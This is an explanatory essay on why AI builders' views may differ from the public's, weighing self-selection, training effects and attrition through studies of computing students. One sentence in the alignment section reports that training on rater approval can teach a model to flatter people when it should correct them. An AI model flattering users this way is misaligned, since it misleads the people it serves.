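# Who Goes into AI Work, and How That Shapes the Field's Views on Ethics, Politics and Safety

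## What is self-selection, and what else could explain the views of people who build AI?

AI builders are the people who research, design or engineer artificial intelligence systems in universities or companies. They make many of the everyday decisions about what those systems do and how carefully to test them, so it matters whether they think about AI roughly as other people do. Suppose a pollster asks a thousand AI builders and a thousand members of the public whether AI will do more good than harm, how dangerous it is and who should control it, and the two groups give clearly different answers. What could explain the difference?

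Self-selection occurs when people with certain traits or views choose a field or an employer more often than other people do. It could explain why people who build AI hold different views from the public, in which case their views already differed before they worked on AI. But the work could instead have changed their minds, which psychologists call socialisation, or colleagues who disagreed could have quit, which they call attrition. Builders may also be mostly young, male and well paid, and share the views common among young, well-paid men in other fields. Employers might also produce the difference by rewarding some opinions and making others awkward to hold.

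These explanations can all be partly true, but how much each contributes matters in practice. If training causes the gap, universities can reduce it by changing the training. If the gap exists because worried people keep resigning from AI companies, better courses won't help much, and it makes more sense to look at why those people leave.

### From degree to laboratory

People reach AI work through a series of choices. A common path begins at 17 or 18 with the choice of a degree, such as computing, mathematics or physics. Some graduates go on to a doctorate in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, while others take an engineering job. Later they choose an employer, such as a university, a bank or a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI). After that, they decide whether to stay.

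People's views can filter them at each of these points. A student who mostly wants to work with people may pick nursing over computing, and a graduate who dislikes advertising may turn down a company that depends on it. The direction of the filter isn't always obvious. One researcher who thinks the most capable models are dangerous may refuse to work at a frontier lab, while another who agrees may join one in the hope of making the models safer. When the filter does favor one view, even a mild leaning at each step can produce a group very different from the one that started out.

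Anthropic tells applicants on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half its technical staff had no machine learning experience before joining, that about half have doctorates, and that some employees never went to college. This is only one company, but it is a reason not to treat computer science students as a stand-in for the people who work in AI laboratories.

Haley and Sidanius (2005), in *Person-Organization Congruence and the Maintenance of Group-Based Social Hierarchy*, define self-selection as the process by which people select their environments. Their examples are a student choosing a major, a new graduate deciding which company to work for and an experienced professional weighing job offers. They are psychologists writing about attitudes to inequality, not AI, but their list of mechanisms also applies well to AI work. One of these mechanisms, selection by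 employers, is easy to confuse with self-selection. Anthropic says that its interviewers will ask candidates what motivates them, and "Put the mission first" is among its published principles. Someone who finds the mission silly may never apply, or may apply and not get the job. Either way that person is missing from the staff, and a survey of the staff can't show which happened.

Socialisation happens after people enter a field. Haley and Sidanius describe it as the shaping of people's values and attitudes by forces such as an institution's rules, incentives and peer pressure. Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, define it more widely, as any change in a person that happens at work and because of the work. The wider definition suits AI better because some of what builders pick up on the job is knowledge. An engineer who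 spends a year watching a model fail at easy tasks may come to worry less about its power and more about its reliability, without any pressure from colleagues. This change may also make her views more accurate.

Attrition is people leaving a field or an employer. It changes the mix of views only if some kinds of people leave more often than others. If the most worried tenth of a laboratory's staff resigns, the average level of worry there falls, although nobody has become less worried. Haley and Sidanius point out that attrition can also affect the earlier steps by changing who applies next and whom the organisation hires.

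### The make-up of the workforce and the interests of employers

Demographics alone could produce a large gap between the views of AI builders and those of the public. In a made-up example, 60 per cent of well-paid young men think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and 40 per cent of everyone else does. If well-paid young men make up a tenth of the public, then 42 per cent of the public is favourable. If they make up nine tenths of AI builders, then 58 per cent of builders are favourable. That is a gap of 16 points, even though builders in the example are no more likely to be favourable than lawyers or salesmen of the same age, sex and income.

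Researchers usually address this by comparing AI builders with people of the same age, gender, education and social class, and measuring how much of the gap in views remains. This is sensible for age and gender, but income is harder to handle because high pay is partly a result of going into AI. If working in AI makes people rich, and being rich makes them relaxed about risk, then comparing builders only with other rich people will hide this effect of the career.

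The effect of employer incentives is harder to establish. Anthropic, for instance, offers its staff equity, a share in the ownership of the company, and will match donations of up to 25 per cent of an employee's equity grant. An employee whose savings grow with the company has a reason to think well of its products, or at least to speak well of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes an argument that AI developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough assessment and management of risk. That argument is about companies, and does not establish whether the incentives affect their employees' private opinions.

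Haley and Sidanius raise the same doubt about workplaces in general, asking whether people adopt the views that suit their workplace or only go along with them in public. They suggest checking whether people answer differently in front of their superiors than in front of their peers. Another check is whether people keep expressing the same views after they leave. Those who only went along should stop once the company no longer pays them, whereas a real change of mind should last longer. The difference matters in AI because an employee who privately disagrees may one day refuse an instruction or go to a journalist, while one who has adopted the company's view has no reason to.

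### Why a single survey cannot separate them

Suppose a university asks its final-year students whether engineers share the blame when other people misuse what they build. Seventy per cent of the history students say yes, but only half of the computing students do. Perhaps computing attracted more students who would say no, and the figures were already 70 and 50 per cent on the first day. Perhaps 70 per cent of both groups said yes on the first day, and the computing course then changed some students' minds. Or perhaps 70 of every 100 new computing students said yes, 40 of those 70 switched to other degrees, and nobody changed their mind. That would leave 30 who say yes and 30 who say no, so half of the remaining students would say yes.

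The final-year survey gives the same result in every case. It is a cross-sectional study, which compares different groups at one moment and so cannot show who changed. A panel study questions the same people at two or more times. If the university surveyed the same students on their first and last days, it would find either a gap that was there from the beginning, particular students who had moved from yes to no, or 40 missing students who had all said yes. Surveying this year's first-years and final-years in the same week would not distinguish these cases, because the final-years may have arrived three years ago with different views from this year's first-years.

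The panel also needs a comparison group. Everybody's opinion of AI may shift after a scandal or a new product, so a change among computing students is hard to interpret without knowing what happened to similar people who studied something else. *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, by Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, gives another reason. Nearly everyone ranks some values high, such as kindness to the people close to them, so a researcher who finds that new nurses prize kindness learns nothing about nursing unless nurses prize it more than other people do.

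Researchers have found good ways to meet these demands. Elchardus and Spruyt (2009), in *The Culture of Academic Disciplines and the Sociopolitical Attitudes of Students*, combined surveys of seven successive intakes of students with a panel that followed one group over time, and used a control group to remove changes that came from outside the degree. Rossetti and colleagues took twelve years of data from a German panel and split the workers into those who joined an occupation, those who stayed in one and those who left. Selection should show up among the joiners, socialisation among the stayers and attrition among the leavers. They studied personality, but the design would work just as well for opinions about AI.

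Even a good panel study can lead researchers to mistake socialisation for self-selection. People adjust to a group before they enter it, as Haley and Sidanius observe, so some socialisation may take place before the choice is final. A teenager who has spent three years on machine learning forums before applying to university may already sound like an AI researcher on the first day of term. Researchers who began a panel study that day would count all of the forums' influence as self-selection.

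Studies in this area often use the standard deviation, which measures how spread out people's answers are and is roughly the distance between a typical person's answer and the average. Researchers use it as a unit for gaps between groups, so that they can compare a gap on a five-point scale with one on a hundred-point scale.

A group average is also a weak guide to any one person's views. If AI builders scored half a standard deviation higher than the public on some measure of optimism about AI, many social scientists would call that a respectable gap. Yet if answers in both groups followed a bell curve, about three builders in ten would still be less optimistic than the average member of the public, and a randomly chosen builder would be more optimistic than a randomly chosen member of the public only about 64 per cent of the time.

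Non-response bias is the error that results when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. If AI researchers who worry about catastrophe are more likely than their colleagues to answer a survey about it, the results will overstate how worried the field is, and sending the survey to more people won't fix this.

### Value questions, alignment and existential risk

Some disagreements about AI concern facts, such as how often a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose. An AI builder can probably answer that better than a bus driver can. Other disagreements concern values, or what people ought to do with AI, such as whether a hospital should use the chatbot at that error rate. Value questions also include how much risk is acceptable, whose consent a company needs before it uses their data or tests a system on them, what counts as fair treatment, and who gets to decide these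 things. Technical skill gives no obvious advantage in answering them, since two people can agree on the odds of an accident and still disagree about whether to run the risk.

Survey questions often mix forecasts with value judgements. The answer to "How worried are you about AI?" depends both on what a person expects to happen and on how bad they think it would be. When builders and the public answer differently, the cause may be different information, different values or both.

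Alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend and value, is also partly engineering and partly a choice about whose intentions and values count. The engineering is difficult. For example, developers commonly train a model to give answers that human raters like, which can teach it to flatter people when it should correct them. As for the choice, the definition given by Bengio and colleagues allows for the intentions and values of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and these will often conflict. They give the example of a person who asks a chatbot what to say to relatives divided over euthanasia for a comatose uncle. Engineering can't settle what the right reply is. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) adds that, in practice, designers can only align a system with some set of beliefs about what is good, because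 nobody has access to the good itself. As the people closest to the system, its builders are well placed to influence which beliefs those are.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, defined it in *Existential Risks* as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He does not count a world war fought with conventional weapons, however horrific, because humanity could eventually recover. Existential risk is not quite the same as extinction risk, but the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford research centre that Bostrom founded, suggested talking about extinction risk where possible because everyone understands it. Applied to AI, existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or that people survive but permanently lose control.

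The likelihood of any of this is a factual question, though a very hard one. How much wealth or medical progress people should give up to make it less likely is a question of values. Builders might disagree with the public on either question.

If the two groups do differ on values, that alone doesn't mean either is at fault. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) starts from the observation that reasonable people disagree widely about which reasons bear on a decision and how much weight each deserves, and concludes that uncertainty is the rational response. Some moral views may simply be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which group is in error. Research on how the public judges technological risk points the same way. Undark's *To Sway Science Skeptics, First Listen to Them* (2018), which discusses the work of the psychologist Paul Slovic, explains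 that taking the public's view of a risk seriously means accepting that ordinary people may have legitimate concerns that experts' assessments leave out, without having to decide that the public is right. According to Slovic, experts also use mental shortcuts and are prone to similar errors.

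## Who enters computer science and machine learning, and what draws them?

Many people who build AI have computing degrees, and the fullest counts of computing students come from North America. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the 55th in an annual series, collects figures from departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates in computing. It leaves out colleges that teach only undergraduates and anyone who learned to program without a degree.

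About three quarters of computer science graduates are men. Women earned 25.1 per cent of bachelor's degrees and 23.6 per cent of doctorates in the field in 2024–25, according to the Computing Research Association's *Bachelor's Programs* and *Doctoral Programs* chapters. Both figures leave out graduates whose gender the departments didn't report. Women's share of doctorates has barely changed in five years.

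Nonresidents (students from abroad) earned 14 per cent of the bachelor's degrees but 50.4 per cent of the 1,909 doctorates. Their true share of doctorates is probably higher, because departments did not report residency for 410 of these graduates. Excluding those 410, the share is 64 per cent. Of the 537 doctoral graduates known to be residents, 14 were Black and 26 were Hispanic.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, is the best collection of figures on AI in particular. It counts US degrees in "AI software-related" subjects and separately estimates the gender of people who publish AI research or invent AI systems.

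| Group | Women | Nonresidents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science bachelor's degrees, 2024–25 | 25% | 14% | Computing Research Association |
| Computer science doctorates, 2024–25 | 24% | 50% | Computing Research Association |
| AI software-related bachelor's degrees, 2024 | 27% | 11% | Stanford HAI |
| AI software-related master's degrees, 2024 | 36% | 67% | Stanford HAI |
| AI software-related doctorates, 2024 | 31% | 55% | Stanford HAI |
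| AI authors and inventors in the US, 2025 | 28% | no figure | Stanford HAI |

Women earn nearly 60 per cent of all US degrees, so every row is far from the student population as a whole. The share of women among AI authors and inventors has stayed flat since 2010 in almost every country Stanford HAI covers, even though the number of people in the field has grown enormously.

### Where the numbers on machine learning run out

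Nobody publishes an official count of machine learning students. The US government's list of degree subjects has had a code for "Artificial Intelligence and Robotics" since 2016, but very few universities use it, and most file these students under general computer science. Stanford HAI therefore used a White House list of AI-relevant subjects, which includes computer programming and applied mathematics as well as AI.

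The number of new AI doctorates depends heavily on the definition. By the White House list, US universities awarded about 6,000 AI software-related doctorates in 2024. The same report also includes a much narrower count from the Taulbee Survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada, in which 442 new AI PhDs took jobs in industry, universities or government that year. The table's 31 per cent figure for women covers the larger group, many of whom will never train a model. Women's share of the 442 could be quite different.

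Job figures have gaps too. In 2025, US departments could not say what kind of job 578 of their 2,093 new computing PhDs had taken. Some people who build AI never appear in these counts because they came from physics or software jobs, or have no degree. Anthropic's description of its technical staff's backgrounds suggests that this group isn't small.

### A changing intake

The mix of students could soon change, because fewer people are choosing computer science. In departments the Computing Research Association has followed since 2020, the number of new computer science majors fell 12.9 per cent in 2025, and the number of new doctoral students fell 15 per cent. The association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely reasons for a steep drop in master's enrolment. The number of degrees awarded still reached a record, because the large classes that entered in the early 2020s were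 graduating.

Some of the missing undergraduates may have chosen a related subject instead. The Computing Research Association found that the number of new bachelor's students across all computing degrees rose by 1.2 per cent, though at a slightly different set of departments.

Stanford HAI links the decline to a weaker market for entry-level programmers, as AI takes over some coding tasks. AI degrees remained popular over the same period, and the number of AI software-related master's graduates rose 17 per cent between 2023 and 2024. Good job prospects are clearly part of what attracts students. If so, a boom brings in some who would have studied something else during a slump. Enrolment figures can't show whether these students' views on ethics differ from those of students who would have enrolled anyway.

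The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that, among students who started in the ten most popular bachelor's fields in autumn 2024, those in computer science were the least likely to return to college.

Most people who earn AI doctorates go into industry, though by a smaller majority than a few years ago. Between 2022 and 2024, the number taking industry jobs rose only from 280 to 288, while the number staying in universities rose from 79 to 145.

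### The programmer who disliked people

The historian Nathan Ensmenger writes in *The Cult of Masculinity in Computing* (2014) that people first thought of programming as women's work, and that it took several decades to come to be seen as masculine. As late as 1967, *Cosmopolitan* ran an article called "The Computer Girls" that described women as "naturals" at programming (discussed in Ensmenger's *Making Programming Masculine*, 2010).

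By then, many employers chose their programmers with tests. Ensmenger describes two kinds, according to a summary by Stanford's Clayman Institute for Gender Research. Aptitude tests used mathematical puzzles, which may have favoured men because men were more likely to have taken mathematics at school. The answers also circulated in college fraternities and other all-male clubs. Personality profiles, which Ensmenger thinks were even more slanted towards men, used questions about likes and dislikes to find applicants who matched the ideal programming "type".

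The best-known profile of programmers came from William Cannon and Dallis Perry of the System Development Corporation, a California software company. In the mid-1960s they gave a standard questionnaire on vocational interests to 1,378 programmers. They based their main analysis on 1,003 of them, all men with at least two years' experience who said they were satisfied with the work. These men resembled other professional men in most ways, but they were more interested in problem solving, mathematics and mechanical pursuits. They were less interested in people and disliked activities that involved close personal contact. Cannon and Perry turned the results into a scoring key for comparing applicants' answers with those of the satisfied programmers.

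A key like this can help create the type it describes. Cannon and Perry measured programmers whom employers had already hired, often through puzzle tests, and who had chosen to stay. They compared them with men in other professions, which could show that programmers were less sociable than, say, lawyers, but not that unsociable people made better programmers. An employer who used the key to choose new staff would be treating a description of existing programmers as a requirement for the job.

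Suppose a firm has 100 programmers, and 60 of them dislike working closely with others. Applicants are evenly split between the two types, but because the firm uses the key to choose among them, 18 of the 20 programmers it replaces each year are succeeded by the unsociable type. After five years, about 80 of its programmers will be unsociable. A psychologist who surveyed them would find strong support for the original profile, even though both types program equally well. Sociable students who hear what programmers are like might then not apply, so selection by employers would have led to self-selection.

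Ensmenger argues that these profiles helped to produce the modern stereotype of the young, male, antisocial programmer. That is plausible, but the tests can't explain everything that followed. In 1984, long after Cannon and Perry's study, women earned about 37 per cent of US computer science bachelor's degrees, well above today's share. Some historians think the story that men took over a women's field in the 1960s is too simple.

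### Interest in people and interest in things

In *Men and Things, Women and People* (2009), Rong Su, James Rounds and Patrick Armstrong pooled results from 47 questionnaires about vocational interests, covering about half a million people. On average, men leaned towards working with things and women towards working with people, and the gap was 0.93 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would lean further towards things than a randomly chosen woman about three times in four. The gap was 1.11 standard deviations for interest in engineering, but only about a third of a standard deviation for science and for mathematics.

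There are several objections to explaining who goes into computing by whether they are more interested in people or things. The first is that the scale puts these interests at opposite ends, so anyone who likes machines counts as less interested in people. Tay, Su and Rounds tested this in 2011 and found that the two interests did not behave like opposites. Many respondents liked both, as a robotics engineer who designs artificial limbs might.

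Women's share of computing also varies much more than a fixed difference in interests would suggest. It was higher in the United States in 1984 than it is now. Stanford HAI reports that in 2023 women made up 12 per cent of bachelor's graduates in information and communication technology in Chile and 40 per cent in Sweden. Women were still a minority at that level in every country with figures, which is consistent with a general difference in interests. Such a difference probably explains only part of the gap, which schools, employers and stereotypes can widen or narrow.

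The most important objection for questions about ethics is that a person's position on this scale is weak evidence about their values. People who like working with things can still care about people. Someone who would rather fix a bug than sit in a meeting, for example, may care a great deal whether a faulty medical device kills its users.

### Goals, and what people think computing is for

Goal congruity theory, which the psychologist Amanda Diekman and her colleagues developed, relates more closely to values because it deals with what people want their work to achieve. Lewis, Bruno and colleagues (2019) explained the theory and tested it on computing students in *Alignment of Goals and Perceptions of Computing Predicts Students' Sense of Belonging*.

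The theory starts from the goals people bring to a career. Communal goals are about working with and helping other people, while agentic goals are about achievement, independence and getting ahead. People lose interest in jobs that seem to offer no way to meet the goals they care about most. Earlier research had found that people see computing as offering fewer chances to meet communal goals than the social or life sciences. It had also found that women, students from some ethnic minorities and students who are the first in their family to attend college tend to hold stronger communal goals. The theory therefore predicts that computing will put off more people from those groups, even if they would be good at it.

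The theory depends on what people believe about computing, whether or not the belief is accurate. It predicts that computing is less likely to put people off if they care less about communal goals or believe that computing is a good way to help others. Entrants who hold that belief may be just as concerned about others as student nurses are.

Lewis and colleagues analysed survey answers from 5,821 students taking computing degrees, about a third of them women. The survey, from autumn 2016, reached students through computing departments at 104 US universities and colleges and a list of earlier participants. The students rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was that their future career let them give back to their community, have a social impact, serve humanity and help others. The average across the four was 3.51, and helping others scored highest, at 3.81.

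Women averaged 3.67 and men 3.45, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The differences by ethnicity were larger. White students averaged 3.38, Asian students 3.63, Latinx students 3.81 and Black students 3.88. The gap between Black and white students was about half a standard deviation, though only 218 respondents were Black.

The students also rated how much a computing career would let them serve humanity, and said whether they felt they belonged in computing. Students whose communal goals were one standard deviation stronger had a slightly weaker sense of belonging, by about 0.13 standard deviations. This link shrank by almost half when Lewis and colleagues controlled for gender, ethnicity and parents' education. The link was weaker among students who thought computing did a lot for humanity, as the theory predicts.

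A clash of goals seems to be a minor part of what makes women feel out of place in computing. Women scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower than men on belonging. Multiplying the gender gap in communal goals by the strength of the link between those goals and belonging gives about 0.03 standard deviations, less than a twentieth of that difference.

The survey is also a poor test of who enters the field, because everyone in it had already chosen computing. It leaves out the students the theory is mainly about, those who quickly decided against computing. Lewis and colleagues also acknowledge that feeling at home in computing might shape students' goals, rather than the other way round.

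Students who choose computing think fairly well of its usefulness. The Computing Research Association's *Students Believe Computing Careers Provide Less Opportunity for Family* covers 11,626 computing undergraduates from the same autumn, probably including many of the same people. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave computing careers 3.61 for the chance to serve humanity, 3.63 for the chance to hold a position of influence in society and only 3.29 for time with family. Without the same ratings from students of medicine or history, it is hard to say whether 3.61 is high, but it does show that the typical computing student doesn't think the field is useless to other people.

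*Distal outcomes of communal goal mismatch* (2025) surveyed 838 students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics at 12 California State universities. In spring 2021, the students answered questions about their communal goals and how far a career in their field would meet them, and they were surveyed again a year later. The researchers registered their predictions in advance. Students who saw too few chances to meet their goals were less likely to intend to pursue a career in their field and identified less strongly with it, but they did not feel that they belonged any less.

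This is better evidence than a single survey, but it gives the theory only modest support. The main analysis explained about 2 per cent of the differences in students' career intentions. The researchers didn't control for students' intentions in 2021, so some may already have been planning to leave when they said their field wasn't meeting their goals. Students who saw more chances to help people than they wanted were also less committed, which suggests that a good fit matters more than the opportunities themselves. Only 12.5 per cent of the students were in computer science, and all were white or Latinx.

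### Social justice among first-year students

Unlike those two studies, *Characterizing First-year Students' Understanding of and Commitment to Social Justice* (Nower, Ceesay and colleagues, 2025) compared computing students with students in other subjects. It drew on 459 responses collected in a required first-year seminar at a large public university in the United States. Fifty-three per cent of computing majors agreed that they were likely to commit to social justice work in their careers, compared with 69 per cent of other students.

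Because these were first-year students, the computing degree can't explain much of the gap, though their attitudes could change later in the degree. Surveying students in a required seminar probably reduced non-response bias. Gender may explain some of the gap, since women were more likely to say yes and computing has few of them. Black students and students who were not US citizens were also more likely to say yes.

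The question measures only one kind of concern for others, and a political one. The American left uses the phrase "social justice" far more than the right does, and it usually refers to inequality between groups. A conservative student who hopes to build cheaper hearing aids might answer no, and so might a student who worries that advanced AI could kill everyone but has never thought of that as social justice. The 16-point gap is therefore good evidence of a difference in attitudes to social justice work at this university, but much weaker evidence that computing students care less about other people.

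The written answers help to explain why a student might answer "no". Nower and colleagues found that the most committed students understood why the work was needed, cared enough to do it, felt able to make a difference and saw computing as a way to do so. A student who lacked only the last of these could care about others but not see how programming would help them, which is much the same problem that goal congruity theory describes.

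### Entrants who want to help

Many computing students care about helping others. More than half of the computing majors in the first-year seminar expected to commit to social justice work. In Lewis and colleagues' survey, the average student rated helping others close to "quite a bit" important, and Black and Latinx students rated communal goals well above the middle of the scale. Women and men in the survey gave similar ratings, 3.68 and 3.64, to computing's potential to serve humanity. These students may have chosen computing because they thought it was useful.

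Universities can also change who enters computer science. *Distal outcomes of communal goal mismatch* cites Harvey Mudd College in California, which redesigned its computing curriculum, offered students research after their first year and paid for conference travel. Within five years, women's share of its computer science graduates rose from 12 per cent to about 40 per cent. The college made these changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped. But people's interests can hardly have changed that much in five years, so the rise probably came from what the college offered.

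### Students outside the United States

Almost all the evidence above about motives comes from American undergraduates. This is a serious limitation for understanding AI researchers, because at least half of the new computer science doctorates in the Taulbee Survey went to people from abroad, most of whom presumably chose computing as teenagers in another country. A student in Hyderabad or Chengdu may choose computer science for quite different reasons than one in California. Family expectations, entrance exams and the hope of a job overseas could all matter more.

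Even basic counts are incomplete. The international graduate figures that Stanford HAI uses stop at 2023 and leave out China, India and much of Africa. Its data on AI authors and inventors include India, which has more of them than any other country covered except the United States. In India, 28 per cent of them are women. The data exclude China, although Chinese institutions produced 17.8 per cent of the world's AI publications in 2024, more than twice the American share.

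## Do technical students arrive with different values, or does training change them?

Computing students at Georgia Tech, a large American university that specialises in engineering, finish their degrees with a weaker sense of professional duty to help others than their classmates do. *Social responsibility attitudes among undergraduate computer science students* (Kreth, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 982 students who graduated between 2017 and 2021, including 184 computing majors. Its 44 questions covered social responsibility attitudes, particularly whether people's professional skills oblige them to help others. On a 1-to-7 scale of this sense of obligation, computing majors averaged 4.84, compared with 5.28 for the whole sample.

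That gap is nearly half a standard deviation. The difference between computing majors and other students is slightly bigger, because the overall average includes the computing majors. The other students averaged about 5.38.

Gender explains only a little of the gap. Men scored 0.34 points lower than women with the same major and background, and they made up 70 per cent of the computing majors but 48 per cent of the whole sample. Multiplying 0.34 by that 22-percentage-point difference accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.44-point gap. After Kreth and colleagues controlled for gender, ethnicity and whether a student was the first in the family to attend college, engineering students still scored 0.36 points higher than computing majors, and science students 0.79 points higher.

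Computing majors averaged 4.84, above the middle of the scale, so they were hardly indifferent. The low response rate is a bigger worry, as only 8.9 per cent of the students who received the survey completed it. People who care about social responsibility are probably more willing to answer 44 questions about it, so the true averages may be lower in every subject. This would distort the gap between subjects only if the effect were stronger in some than in others.

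Kreth and colleagues surveyed each student only once, near graduation, so they can't tell when the gap appeared. They suspect that self-selection plays a significant part, because engineering students in different branches already seem to differ when they arrive. Canney and Bielefeldt, who designed the questionnaire that the Georgia Tech team adapted, surveyed civil, environmental and mechanical engineering students at five American universities. According to a review by Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, environmental engineers had the strongest social responsibility attitudes and mechanical engineers the weakest. The differences were widest among first-year students, whereas they should be widest among students about to graduate if the courses were producing them. Nower and colleagues' finding of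 a gap in attitudes to social justice work among first-years also suggests that some of the difference comes before the training.

### Following the same students

The sociologist Erin Cech did much to start the argument over whether technical degrees reduce students' concern for the public. *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010) followed 245 students who began engineering degrees in 2003 at MIT, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Smith College and Olin College. In their first and third years, the students rated the importance of several factors to a successful career on a scale of 1 to 5. Their rating for understanding the consequences of technology fell from 4.39 to 3.94, while their rating for professional and ethical responsibilities fell only from 4.31 to 4.19. By their fourth year, they also cared less about goals such as improving society and helping people in need.

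In a 2014 paper, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, Cech studied 326 students and again found that their concern for public welfare declined significantly. In an interview with NSPE, the US society for professional engineers, she attributed the decline to what the culture of engineering values, not to cold-hearted people. One part of this culture is the belief that engineers can and should keep politics out of technical work, which makes a question about who gets hurt sound like a distraction. Another is the ranking of technical skill above social skill. The third is the belief that talent and effort mostly determine where people end up, which makes inequality look less like anyone's problem.

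The students' descriptions of their courses fit this account. On a scale of 1 to 4, first-years rated their programme's emphasis on maths and science foundations at 3.73 and on ethical and social issues at 2.81. Cech also found that students who thought their programme put more emphasis on such issues tended to be more concerned about public welfare.

This last finding is weaker than it sounds because both measures come from the same students. Somebody who loses interest in ethics may also stop noticing when a lecturer brings it up. The four colleges also differed in how much they emphasised public engagement, yet *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education* reports that their students' beliefs about public welfare were much alike. If that emphasis were the main influence on students' beliefs, the colleges should have differed more.

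A more basic problem is that Cech followed only engineering students. Students may become less idealistic at university whatever they study, and a group that starts at 4.39 out of 5 has much more room to fall than to rise. Without a comparison group, such as history students, it's impossible to know how much of the decline is due to studying engineering.

Howland and colleagues repeated the exercise at four other American universities and found no decline. Between 2015 and 2019, they surveyed engineering students in their first, fifth and eighth semesters, and 226 students answered all three surveys. Their social consciousness stayed steady, and they became modestly better at recognising the right course of action in ethical dilemmas. Throughout their degrees, they rated health and safety as the most important consideration in engineering.

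The two studies used different questions at different colleges, and their students started twelve years apart, so either result could be right for its own students. Dropout could also matter, because Howland and colleagues lost 70 per cent of their original 757 students. If the students who became cynical were the ones who stopped answering surveys about ethics, the remaining 226 would look steadier than their classmates were.

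*Influences and inhibitors in STEM undergraduate social responsibility development* (Schiff, Lee and colleagues, 2025) followed Georgia Tech students from entry, using almost the same questionnaire as the graduation survey, which Schiff had also worked on. The team invited all 2,995 students who were about to start in 2017, and 845 responded. In spring 2021, 124 of them completed the questionnaire again, about 4 per cent of the original intake. Their average score for feeling a professional duty to help others had fallen from 5.65 to 5.43. The score fell for 76 students, rose for 45 and stayed the same for three. Students' awareness of social problems, and their belief that their profession could help to solve them, hardly changed.

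That is a fall of about 0.3 standard deviations, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. The cause is harder to identify because the second survey took place a year into the Covid pandemic, when many people may have felt less able to help others. The fall is also weak evidence about computing in particular, because the 124 students came from many subjects, and a fall across the whole university can't explain why computing majors score lower than their classmates.

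Schiff and colleagues came closer to answering the question by comparing students who had the same score at entry and similar backgrounds. Among these students, engineering majors finished about 0.17 to 0.19 points lower than the others on the overall social responsibility score, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. This is evidence that the gap developed during the degree, though it rests on about 73 engineers and 51 other students. The others included computing majors, who had scored lower than engineers in the graduation survey.

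Students attributed little influence to their courses, good or bad. Sixty-eight per cent said they engaged with social responsibility at least monthly on their own, such as by reading the news or watching videos, and 59 per cent did so in conversations with friends, but only 20 per cent did so in courses for their major. Those who engaged more also finished with higher scores than their entry scores would predict. This doesn't prove that reading about injustice makes people more responsible, because students whose concern is growing for some other reason will probably read more about injustice.

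The team also interviewed 19 students twice. Most had become a little more aware of social problems, often because of the 2020 protests over racial justice, but many had grown less confident that they could do anything about them at work. Some attributed this loss of confidence to summer internships, where they saw how companies make decisions. An aerospace engineering student said that doing good was a lower priority than avoiding harm: "making sure I'm not doing bad is a high priority for me." In the survey, students divided ten stones among eight career priorities. By graduation they gave salary an average of 0.39 more stones than at entry, while the change for helping others was too small to distinguish from zero.

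There was also some sign that students sorted themselves by values after they arrived. Among those whose overall score rose, 24 per cent said concerns about social responsibility had contributed to their changing or adding a major or minor, compared with 12 per cent of those whose score fell. With so few students, this difference could be chance, but such movement would make a subject's graduates look less concerned even if the teaching had changed nobody's mind.

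*Let's Teach Computer Science Majors to Be Good Citizens* (Núñez, Mayhew and colleagues, 2021), an opinion article on the education news site EdSurge, draws on a study that followed students at more than 120 American colleges. At the start and end of college, students rated how strongly they agreed that they were working to foster justice, often thought about global problems and how to help solve them, were taking steps to improve lives around the world, and were learning about people of other religions and cultures. Using more than 5,500 responses, the team found that the number of computer science majors who strongly agreed fell over the four years, and that by the end computing majors ranked below students in every other major.

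This is the most direct evidence that computing students change during their degrees. But the article doesn't report the size of the fall, the number of computing majors or how many students dropped out of the study. The statements also measure activity as much as attitude. A student who still cares about global poverty but spends the final year on a large programming project might stop agreeing with "I am currently taking steps to improve the lives of people around the world."

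### Three hundred thousand graduates

*Changing Minds* (Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer, 2025), by far the largest study of how degrees affect students' views, is mainly about politics. It uses surveys from the Higher Education Research Institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, which asks students the same questions when they start college and again when they graduate. The main analysis covers about 300,000 students who entered 477 American colleges between 1990 and 2015. Students rated their political views on a five-point scale from far left to far right.

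Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer compared students' politics at graduation across subjects, using the natural sciences as the baseline. They controlled statistically for college and entry year, and for each student's politics on arrival, views on abortion, gun control and taxes, life goals and intended major. For example, two students might match on all of these and both plan to study physics, but one graduates in physics and the other in mechanical engineering. If the engineer is further to the right at graduation, engineering is a plausible cause.

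Students who took economics or business graduated about 0.14 standard deviations to the political right of comparable natural science students, engineering students about 0.06 to the right, and humanities and social science students about 0.09 to the left. The difference for engineers is so small that, if political views followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen engineer would be to the right of a randomly chosen comparable natural scientist about 52 times in 100. For comparison, the gap between men and women when they entered college was 0.14 standard deviations.

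In the paper's main results, studying engineering makes students 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to call themselves liberal or far left. The tables that use the full five-point scale also place engineers to the right. Compared with natural scientists, engineers became less supportive of higher taxes on the wealthy, national health care and gun control. One sentence in the introduction gives the effect on liberal or far-left identification as an increase of the same size, which is almost certainly a slip. Some appendix tables also show positive figures for engineering in rows labelled as the left-wing share. Those labels are probably wrong, because the same rows show business students moving left and social science students moving right, against everything else in the paper.

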